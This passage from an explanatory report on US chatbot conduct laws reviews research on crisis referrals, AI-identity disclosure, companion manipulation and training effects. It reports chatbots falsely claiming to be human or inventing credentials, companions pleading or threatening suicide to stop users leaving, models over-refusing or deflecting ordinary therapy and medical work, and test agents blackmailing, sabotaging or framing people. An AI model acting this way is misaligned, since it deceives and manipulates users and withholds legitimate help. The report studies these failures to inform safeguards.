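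The median model did worse at calming the person down, meeting 46 percent of the criteria. Scores barely changed as the danger grew, from 70 percent when the user was planning to 72 percent when the user was already acting. Length inflated some scores, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The top model's median reply ran to 747 words, which someone in acute distress may not read, and adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh.

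K-Bench and DistressBench both tested models through developer access rather than the phone apps people use, and neither followed real patients. A higher score means that clinicians would prefer the reply. That is a good reason to want a higher score, but nobody has shown that users who get such replies are more likely to call for help or to survive.

### Teenagers, and the period before the laws

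*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful baseline. The team analyzed its data between March and July 2025, before any of the conduct statutes was in force. One researcher posed as three different teenagers, one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one using drugs or alcohol, and presented each case to 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. Two pediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

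| Rating | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Recognized the need for more care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

Comparing that 11 percent with the 5 and 18 percent that Liao and colleagues found a year later can't show that the laws changed nothing. The two studies used different apps and users, and Brewster's covered assault and substance use as well as suicide. The later chats also reflected life in Singapore, and an operator may show its crisis notice only where a law requires one.

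None of these studies ran the same test on the same products before and after a law took effect. The Youth AI Safety Institute repeated its tests of ChatGPT after the teen mode appeared in August 2026, but SB 243 had been in force since January. According to Fowler, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent on prompts that clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, while ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't refer them to a crisis service. Some of the prompts concerned conditions other than suicidal thoughts, so not every reply without a hotline would have breached the law.

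These products change faster than researchers can publish. By the time the Singapore results came out in October, OpenAI had already released two successors to GPT-5.5. A score therefore describes a product as it was during one summer, and a regulator would have to rerun the test to assess the current version.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, run with Stanford psychiatrists and using teen accounts where available. The chatbots handled clear single messages about suicide fairly well but missed signs of psychosis, mania and eating disorders that emerged gradually. Apps built for mental health may be no safer. In Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, the popular therapy app Wysa got the worst rating, and apps that involved licensed professionals did better.

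Eating disorders will test Washington's broader protocol. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* found that two chatbots answered questions about food and weight from fictional teenagers with lists of advice and didn't ask about their circumstances. Without asking, a chatbot can't tell a passing worry from an illness. When one of the teenagers kept asking how to lose weight quickly, the chatbots did explain why it was a bad idea at that age.

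### Which failures the statutes catch

The tests reveal several distinct failures, and a crisis protocol written around referrals catches some much better than others.

| Failure | Wording that catches it |
|---|---|
| No referral | Every state's crisis protocol |
| A referral with harmful content | SB 243 and Washington, if the content promotes or describes self-harm; Adam's Law, if it encourages a child |
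| A referral that ends the conversation | None |
| No further help after a refusal | Oregon, if the user still expresses suicidal thoughts |
| A foreign hotline | Oregon, which names 988 |

A missing referral is the clearest sign of a possible violation, but a single miss doesn't prove one, because SB 243 and New York's 2025 law regulate the operator's protocol rather than each reply. The operator of a companion app that gave no referral in 82 percent of its planning chats with Californians would have trouble showing that it had a working protocol. It might still have one if the app showed referrals in a notice outside the chat that the researchers' transcripts left out.

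A reply that includes both a crisis referral and harmful content is harder to classify. In one of the Singapore chats, Grok gave the 13-year-old persona two crisis lines and told her in the same reply, "You're allowed to cry and wish you could vanish." That sentence doesn't describe a method or plainly encourage her to act. New York's coming ban on sycophancy toward minors might cover it, depending on how the state defines sycophancy.

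These studies recorded hardly any referrals that ended the conversation, partly because tests through developer access bypass the part of the product that would close the chat. Rein and colleagues found something similar in one model, whose filter returned no text in 7.5 percent of conversations. This happened in 34 percent of conversations where the user's agitation was escalating but in under 1 percent of those about suicide planning, so the filter seems to have reacted to tone more than to danger. No statute requires a chatbot to continue the conversation after giving a referral. Oregon's duty to intervene further doesn't help, because once the chat has closed, the user can't write anything that would trigger it.

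Grok gave the girl two American crisis lines, though her persona lived in Singapore. The study's definition of a protective reply doesn't distinguish local numbers from foreign ones, so Grok's reply wasn't labeled harmful for this. US state laws wouldn't help her either. A user in Portland who got only a British number could cite Oregon's requirement to supply 988, but SB 243 doesn't expressly require a hotline the user can reach. Operators can usually estimate a user's country from the internet connection and look up a local service, as Claude.ai's crisis banner does. When Claude Opus 5 had no location, it gave numbers for the United States and Britain and a website for finding help elsewhere.

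## Experiments on AI-identity reminders and human-like personas

An operator can use a banner in the interface or a sentence in the chatbot's next reply to remind users that they are talking to an AI. A banner always has the right wording, and the software can log when it appeared. A sentence in the reply is harder to overlook, but the model may soften it or leave it out. A chatbot playing a devoted boyfriend might present the reminder as something the company makes him say.

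### Running the clock

The usual interval between reminders is three hours, though MultiState lists hourly reminders for minors in Connecticut and Washington. The timer most naturally starts when the user sees the opening notice. It should run on the operator's server and be tied to the account, because a timer stored on the device would restart when the user switched from a phone to a laptop.

Idle time makes reminders harder to schedule. If someone leaves a chat open overnight, the reminder timer should pause after a few minutes without a message. If a reminder comes due while the user is away, the software can show it before the chatbot's next reply and only then reset the timer.

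Most chats probably end long before three hours, so a clock that resets at every break may never trigger its first reminder, and most users will see only the opening notice. A child on the default time limits in Adam's Law could never reach a three-hour reminder. Designers who want to interrupt overuse act much sooner. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a dialog that appears after 20 minutes and asks whether to exit or continue.

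Voice products need another method because a phone call can't show a banner. The software can play a recorded notice at the start and repeat it at each interval, waiting for a gap between turns. A recording is more reliable than asking the model to say the words, but the software should also add the notice to the transcript that the model reads. Otherwise, the model may give an irrelevant answer when a user asks "What was that?" In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose that the model itself say it is an AI whenever a user asks, partly because voice products may have no screen.

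### Do reminders change how people respond?

The best evidence on plain labels comes from a preregistered July 2026 experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 British adults chatted briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a permanent banner identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included persuading the user and hiding that goal.

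| | No label | AI label | AI label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the policy, on a 100-point scale | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

The study was large enough to rule out an effect of the plain label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. This is likely because 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. Revealing the instructions, which gave people new information, halved the chatbot's persuasive effect.

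A similar notice for a companion app might tell users that the company earns more the longer they chat. None of these experiments tested such a notice, but it would at least tell most users something they don't already have in mind.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the situation was closer to companionship: 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on trust, on how understood people felt, or on their wish to use the chatbot again. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and the wish to return by 0.15. But people remained just as convinced that they were in the right and were no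 more willing to make amends.

That last result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The team had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and the data are consistent with the stronger warnings having reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.2. A benefit that small, if it exists, would hardly justify relying on a banner to protect someone from a flattering chatbot.

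The case for disclosure is stronger when people would otherwise believe they are talking to a human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers were written in advance, some by people and some by a language model. Across two studies with a total of 492 students, the researchers varied whether they described the partner as a human or an AI.

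Students who thought they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner (3.72 compared with 4.17, or about a quarter of a standard deviation) and gave answers about 8 percent shorter. But closeness still rose clearly over the 15 minutes with the AI label. The study compared a true label with a false one, so it supports a notice at the start and a ban on claims to be human. It doesn't show that repeating the notice three hours later has any effect.

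People are often unsure whether they are talking to a human or an AI, but seldom when they use companion chatbots. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on a survey of 503 people in Britain. In that survey, 63 percent had at some point been unsure which they were talking to, mostly in customer service. Of 356 reports collected from the survey and Reddit, only seven concerned an AI companion or therapist. Many of the conduct statutes exempt customer service bots, so the reminders these laws require mostly go to people who have chosen to talk to a machine.

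Repetition may weaken reminders further. Gausen and colleagues, citing research on how users treat warnings, caution that people stop noticing interface labels. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5 percent of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one, which suggests that such labels are now so familiar that people assume they are there. Nearly everyone who saw the label recalled it, but after only one short chat. People who use a companion chatbot and have dismissed the same banner many times may well respond differently.

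### Knowledge, attachment and loneliness

Longer studies also give little reason to think that knowing a chatbot is an AI protects people from its effects. In an experiment by the research network CESifo, half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days and the rest carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the chatbot group found the conversations pleasant but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others, and ate more meals alone. Osmonbekov doesn't say how large these changes were. The participants knew they were typing to chatbots, which evidently didn't prevent the harm.

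Smaller trials are more reassuring about chatbot use itself. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for 21 days and found no overall social harm. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger effects on their social lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Neither voice nor the type of conversation made a significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this result doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes.

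None of these trials tested reminders, so it is still unknown whether a reminder gets anyone to log off sooner. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because people who saw the persuasive chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages after the required part of the chat than those who saw no label (3.4 compared with 3.0).

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, go further and argue that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. People may even confide more because a machine won't judge them or spread gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. A reminder may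 also worsen the loneliness of someone who feels that only the chatbot cares. They fear that, in the most extreme case, a user might see suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality.

The claim about attachment is well supported. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes the case of a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot and felt something like grief when an update made it colder, despite knowing it wasn't human.

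The evidence is mixed on whether people confide more in a partner they believe is an AI. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), four of 22 participants disclosed more because their partner was an AI. But in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, students' word choice suggested that they disclosed about as much whether their partner was labelled an AI or a human.

The claim about distress is still a hypothesis, because none of the experiments measured how isolated people felt after repeated reminders. Such a study would be hard to run ethically with people in crisis, but researchers could start with lonely adults who are not suicidal.

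An operator can reduce the risk without breaking the law. According to WUWM (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo caution against placing reminders inside the conversation, which is a reason to use a banner instead of a sentence from the model. They also want to know when reminders should pause. An operator can't skip a required reminder but can send one early. If the user is talking about football at two hours and 40 minutes, the software can show the banner then instead of at three hours, when it could interrupt a disclosure of suicidal thoughts.

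### Whether models admit to being an AI

A banner is of little use if the chatbot then says it's a real person. Whether it does depends on the model, its instructions and the wording of the question.

*RealityTest* put direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" to 17 text models and six speech models assigned roles such as a bank's service agent or an AI companion. People in 49 countries wrote or spoke the questions. Text models clearly disclosed that they were AI in 8 to 92 percent of replies, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, and GPT-5.1 reached 86 percent, while the older GPT-4o reached 13 percent. Google's models were among the lowest. Developers have since released successors to many of these models, so the spread is more informative than the ranking. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can change this behavior a great deal through training.

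For text, the wording of the question explained 26 percent of the variation in disclosure, compared with 18 percent for the choice of model. Even Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time for some phrasings. An operator that tests its chatbot with one or two standard questions could therefore get a misleadingly good result. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose more often, less often or just as often, depending on the subject.

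Speech models scored lower, between 10 and 57 percent. But Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text. Operators with a voice product should test it separately.

An evasive reply such as "That's kinda deep for me" counts as a failure in these scores, but it might not breach a rule that bans only claims to be human. Washington's law also requires measures against output that conflicts with the AI notice, and an operator that tolerated evasive answers would risk violating that requirement.

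A related problem is that models acknowledge being an AI less often when given a professional role. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. More than 99 percent of replies acknowledged being an AI under neutral instructions, but only 36 percent did when the model had a professional role. On the first question, the rate was 3.8 percent for models playing a neurosurgeon and 35.4 percent for those playing a financial advisor. One model claimed to have completed a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Larger models did not reliably disclose that they were AI more often.

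The table shows how much the instructions matter. The figures from *RealityTest* are for six of the best performers.

| Test | Instruction | Replies that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|---|
| *RealityTest*, asked directly | No role | 75–91% |
| | A role | 52–78% |
| | An order never to say it is an AI | 3–27% |
| Diep, asked about expertise | Neurosurgeon | 23% |
| | Neurosurgeon, described as role-play | 12% |
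| | Neurosurgeon, told to prioritize honesty | 26% |
| | Neurosurgeon, told to answer honestly about its "true nature" | 67% |

A general instruction to be honest barely helped, perhaps because the models treated the surgeon's life story as true. The specific sentence worked much better, although its effect varied by model, from a small drop in disclosure to a rise of nearly 90 percentage points. Any operator can easily add that sentence, but has to check that it works on the model it uses.

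An instruction to always disclose that the chatbot is an AI won't stop someone who wants it to lie. When Gausen and colleagues combined this instruction with one never to admit being an AI, disclosure stayed below 25 percent. In apps where users write their own characters, a user can put "never break character" in the description, so the operator needs either a model trained to disclose regardless of the description or a filter on the output.

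### Allowing fiction but not deception

Gausen and colleagues propose distinguishing questions about a chatbot's identity from questions about its role. Under their proposal, the chatbot must truthfully answer "Are you a human?", which is about identity, but may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?", which are about roles. They also treat "Are you a woman?" as a question about a role, because a persona can have a gender. The chatbot can play a character, provided it breaks character when someone directly asks whether it's a person.

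In post-training, a developer can use pairs of examples to teach a model to stay in character but disclose that it is an AI when the user asks. In one such pair, the model plays a ship's captain. When another character asks whether the captain is a coward, a reply in character earns a high score. When the user asks whether a real person is typing, a reply earns a high score if it says no and offers to continue the story. The developer should include examples in which the system prompt forbids disclosure, so that the model learns which instructions an operator or user cannot override.

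An output filter can add a second check by detecting an identity question and blocking any reply that doesn't answer it. The operator can update the filter quickly, but users may find ways around it, and a company that controls its own deployment can remove it.

The line is easy to state but fails in several situations. Suppose a suspect in a user's detective story asks the detective, "Are you human?" A rule triggered by the words alone would interrupt the story. A rule that depended on sincerity would avoid this, but the model would have to guess what the user meant. When it's unsure, it should say it is an AI, because an unnecessary interruption delays a novelist by a few seconds, while a false answer could do far more harm to a confused user.

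Indirect questions are a bigger problem. When *RealityTest* asked people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31 percent of their messages asked directly. Another 18 percent asked about the other party's life, with questions such as "Are you married?", and 11 percent asked for a demonstration such as a video call. People were less direct in dating situations, probably because a direct question would insult a real match. Under the proposed line, a companion could answer "No, I'm single" to someone who was sincerely trying to find out whether it was real.

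The same goes for the neurosurgeon's training. "Where did you do your residency?" is about the role, but a patient may use the answer to decide whether to follow the advice. A better rule would also forbid invented credentials and life history whenever the user might act on them. That rule requires judgment, so a filter would struggle to enforce it, and developers would mostly have to rely on model training.

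Gausen and colleagues considered a fixed safe phrase that would always make a chatbot disclose that it is an AI. They rejected it because many users wouldn't know the phrase, it would suit some languages better than others, and anyone who wanted to deceive people would know which phrase to disable. They also concede that disclosure only when asked doesn't help people who never think to ask. A notice at the start of the conversation reaches some of those people, so operators need both the notice and disclosure when asked.

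The distinction may not matter for minors in New York, because S9051B seems to rule out human characters regardless of what the chatbot admits when asked. Telling a teenager "Yes, I'm your girlfriend" would be truthful enough under the proposed line but would still break the rules on romance in several states.

### Human-like cues

A chatbot can admit to being an AI and still act as if it needs the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied this behavior by adjusting a model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions increased users' attachment, reliance on the chatbot and willingness to share personal information. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, so toning down an extremely clingy persona could increase attachment, and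 an operator would need to measure attachment after making such a change.

Invented personal history is another powerful cue. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, students who believed both partners were human felt closer to the AI than to real people after discussing emotional subjects (4.48 compared with 3.85). The AI's answers contained more language about feelings, relationships and the self, and students felt closer to partners who used more of it. The AI also made up treasured memories, since it had none to share. The comparison used only six human and six AI partners, but it suggests that a rule against fictional autobiography could reduce attachment more than an AI-identity banner does.

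### Appeals when the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what companion apps do when someone tries to leave. They sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps after four exchanges of small talk. PolyBuzz responded with emotional manipulation 59 percent of the time, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.AI 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did, which shows that a companion app can be built without these appeals.

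The team then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
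| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

All five appeals kept people longer than the polite farewell. The hint had by far the largest effect, raising the number of messages by 1.3 standard deviations, and it worked through curiosity. The others worked partly by making people angry enough to argue. Guilt didn't explain any of the effects, even for the plea, and neither did enjoyment. Of the people who replied, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it, as they might be with a person.

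The statutes don't match these results well. The Washington and Oregon rules on acting lonely or abandoned describe the weakest appeal in the table, while the hint, the most effective one, doesn't sound lonely. The rule against discouraging breaks in Adam's Law might cover the hint, and so might Oregon's rule on rewards meant to prolong use. An operator could comply with the narrower wording by removing only the needy replies and still use the hint. It would also have a business reason to remove the needy replies, because a later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues found that needy and coercive replies made people want to quit the app the most.

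Staying an extra minute and a half does little harm to an adult in a single paid session, but the time could add up for a teenager who says goodnight to a chatbot every evening. Guilt may also affect people more in an ongoing relationship than after 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some companions claimed to need the user's care or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't show how common such appeals are, but it does show that they can be much harsher than those in the experiment.

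Goodbyes are easy to detect. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 common phrases and found a farewell in 12 to 23 percent of conversations on three platforms, rising to more than half in some of the longest. An operator can use a similar list to trigger a check on the chatbot's next reply. Before release, it can also send the chatbot a few hundred goodbyes and count the appeals to stay, including hints and unfinished stories. Some of those tests should follow weeks of simulated conversation, and some should end the relationship rather than just the chat, since a test of four friendly exchanges would have missed the suicide threat.

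## Training experiments on how conduct rules spread to other behavior

Training a chatbot on examples of polite farewells can stop it from pleading with users who say goodbye. The same weights also produce its medical answers, jokes and replies to people in crisis, so the training may change conversations unrelated to goodbyes.

### Why a narrow rule can spread

Models represent related traits in overlapping ways. A trait such as warmth can correspond to a direction in the model's activations, like the assistant persona that Lu and colleagues measured. Suppose warmth and compliance each have a direction, separated by an angle θ. Training that moves the activations a distance d toward warmth also moves them d × cos θ toward compliance. At 60 degrees, compliance rises half as much as warmth, and at 90 degrees it doesn't change. Cheung and Yang (2026) found tentative evidence in *Low-Agreeableness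 Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that choosing better training examples can reduce this overlap.

The model may also infer what sort of character would follow the rule. In pretraining it learned the writing patterns of many kinds of people, so each new example is evidence about who is speaking. The probability of a character given the examples is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that such a character would write those examples.

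Suppose a chatbot is trained on examples that answer every mention of suicide with a hotline number and nothing else. If a clerk worried about liability would reply that way 90 percent of the time and a good counselor 30 percent, each example favors the clerk by three to one, and five examples together favor the clerk by 243 to one. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but a model that learned to respond like the clerk might also answer questions about medicine and law defensively.

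The clearest evidence that training on one behavior affects others comes from training on harmful material. In 2025, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts their most telling control, in which the effect largely disappeared when they changed the apparent purpose of the same code by presenting it as material for a security course.

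Later work examined the models' internal features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers in one narrow field activates features of a "misaligned persona", and that a little harmless training can reverse the effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training that induced misalignment in four open models strengthened features linked to deception and weakened those linked to safety and the assistant's identity. In the persona subspace paper, keeping the relevant directions out of the activations during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero.

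A developer following a conduct statute would train on careful replies, so a rule about break reminders is unlikely to make a chatbot malicious. The more practical danger is that the chatbot learns from manipulative farewells collected to train a detector, so the developer has to keep them out of the examples the chatbot imitates.

### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained models to sound warmer and measured other traits. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

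| Message to the model | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| A plain question | 7.4 percentage points |
| A question from a user who is sad | 11.9 points |
| A question with the user's false belief | 11 points |
| A question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics. A developer that ran only those standard tests would have missed the damage.

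Training of any kind can harm a model, so the team also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This is mildly good news for operators facing New York's ban on flattery, since a less effusive persona isn't necessarily less accurate.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth caused the errors. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm rewrites and once with the original replies. On the three question sets for which both teams reported accuracy, the models lost an average of 5.9 points after training on the warm rewrites and 6.3 points after training on the original replies.

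In these small models, the old chat logs explain the whole loss, but this may not hold for larger ones. The unchanged replies are a cleaner control than the cold ones, because a concise style may improve accuracy and hide damage from the training itself. But Shi and colleagues used smaller models, which are easier to damage, and about ten times as many conversations. Their sycophancy test also couldn't show much added harm, because the models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93 percent of the time before any training.

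Warmth probably reduces accuracy somewhat in larger models. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the loss was worse when the user was sad, which general damage from training wouldn't obviously explain. That pattern isn't well established, though. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to their questions, trivia scores held steady or fell, but honesty under pressure improved in every version of the two models they tested. Training the large models on the original replies would be an easy way to check whether warmth causes the loss.

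The effect of warmth training also depends on the example dialogues. Cheung and Yang found that generic warmth training made two of four small models easier to talk into harmful answers. When they rewrote the users as skeptical and blunt, and the assistant as warm but calming, all four models became harder to manipulate and still sounded warmer than before. Ordinary warm dialogues mostly show a kind assistant agreeing with a pleasant user, so a model needs examples of kindness without agreement to learn that it can be kind without agreeing.

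### Training against sycophancy

Laws against flattery raise the opposite worry, that a model trained to disagree will become cold. Shi and colleagues offer some evidence. They built a set of 4,803 examples in which the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics and law, professional for medicine and safety, warm for emotional support, and firm where the user wanted agreement (14.6 percent of the set).

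| Model | Answers that resisted sycophancy | Counseling score | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% → 9.6% | 3.47 → 3.57 | 50% → 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% → 7.9% | 3.95 → 3.69 | 31% → 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 4.3% → 5.6% | 3.55 → 3.58 | 68% → 62% |

Only Llama's gain in resisting sycophancy is clearly larger than chance would explain, and even after that gain it gave the sycophantic answer nine times in ten. Empathy did not consistently fall. All six further measures of it rose for Llama, while five fell for Qwen. The warm examples in the training mix may have protected empathy, so a developer that trained only on firm replies could get a worse result.

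Honesty didn't reliably improve along with resistance to sycophancy. The test had only 125 questions, so the drops for Llama and DeepSeek may be due to chance. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that flatters less will also be more truthful. The training also reduced the share of programming problems Llama solved, from 43 percent of a test set to 32 percent.

The wording of the training examples probably needs to vary widely. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the form of a user's message, its perspective and the certainty it expresses all affect how sycophantic the reply is. A model trained only on users who say "I'm sure I'm right" may still flatter users who only hint at it.

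### Safety habits in the wrong place

Crisis training can produce a form of over-refusal, in which a model refuses or deflects harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. In the emotional tests by Shi and colleagues, the original Llama model sometimes referred people with ordinary medical questions to a crisis service instead of answering. Its accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 percent when the question came with an emotional remark. After the training with varied tones, it fell only from 50 to 46 percent, so developers can reduce the problem.

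Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) make the strongest criticism of safety training in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B on 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy. In this treatment for trauma, the patient recalls a terrible event in detail and stays with the memory until it becomes bearable. A therapist who interrupts the recall to offer comfort can reinforce the avoidance the treatment is meant to end.

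The models often interrupted the exercise to tell patients to feel their feet on the floor or take a slow breath. Three of the four used the phrase "you are safe" in more than a third of their replies. Three AI judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services where they didn't belong. Gemini accounted for 139 of these and Sonnet for 2. Gemini told a patient who was remembering a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

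These are real failures for a therapy product, but the study doesn't show that safety training caused them. It didn't test versions of the models without that training, and a model could also learn to comfort distressed people from ordinary human writing. Sonnet's low count suggests that a safety-trained model can tell a memory from an emergency. The judges disagreed widely on what was therapeutically appropriate. The sharp drop at the highest level of danger is based on six scenarios, and the paper gives Sonnet's score there as both 0.72 and 0.33.

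The second half of the study shows the conflict with the statutes more clearly. The models did written exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a client learns to question an unhelpful thought. For 29 of the exercises, the researchers added a remark such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself". Sonnet usually completed the exercise, but the judges flagged added safety content in 31 percent of their assessments, up from 0.7 percent without the remark. The researchers count the added content as interference, but SB 243 would require the operator to refer that client to a crisis service, and many clinicians would also want to ask about the remark before returning to the exercise.

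GPT-OSS-20B instead completed fewer of the exercises when the remark was present, 71 percent compared with 92 percent without it. Suhas and colleagues attribute this to safety training, though some replies stopped mid-sentence, which could equally reflect a small model's limited capability. The remark barely affected Gemini and Qwen, which had interrupted the trauma exercises so often. The models evidently don't share one general level of caution that a developer could raise or lower.

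Developers can respond by training on pairs of similar messages that need different replies. For example, the model continues an exercise when a patient describes a past assault as part of it, but leaves the exercise when the patient stops and says that they want to die tonight, so that it can respond to that.

### Rules and reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether showing a model the right behavior is enough. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional tests. In these tests, Claude worked as an autonomous agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal. Dataset sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

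| Training data | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar temptations, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with the right action and reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples in which a model resisted almost the same temptation as in the test barely helped. Adding the reasons for resisting helped a great deal. Examples of the model advising someone else about a dilemma worked as well with far less text, even though the model did not face the dilemma itself.

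The results on separate audits matter more. In those audits, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

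The quality of the answers explains part of this. Misbehavior rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each advice reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The effect credited to reasons may therefore come partly from better-written replies. These results also come from one company testing its own models, and the tests involved agents with tools rather than chatbots talking to lonely people.

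None of the experiments described here trained a model on the text of a conduct statute. The closest one, also part of the Anthropic work, trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. But unlike the constitution, which includes long explanations, New York's list of unsafe features bans flattery without defining it. A model trained on documents about that list might learn to recite it without learning much about how to act in cases it omits.

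These results make it reasonable to expect that training on the purpose of a rule will carry over to new situations better than training on its wording, but they don't show how much a particular statutory clause would change a model's accuracy or honesty. Some clauses may need little generalization. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific trick for getting past safeguards, and a false answer to "Are you human?" is a fairly narrow problem.

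Developers can supply the reasons a statute leaves out. Suppose a 14-year-old asks whether the chatbot misses her at night. A training reply of "I'm not allowed to discuss feelings" follows the rule but teaches the model to be evasive. In a better reply, the chatbot says that it is an AI, that it doesn't spend the night waiting for her and that it won't pretend otherwise, and then asks who she talks to when she feels alone.

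### Penalties for what a detector can see

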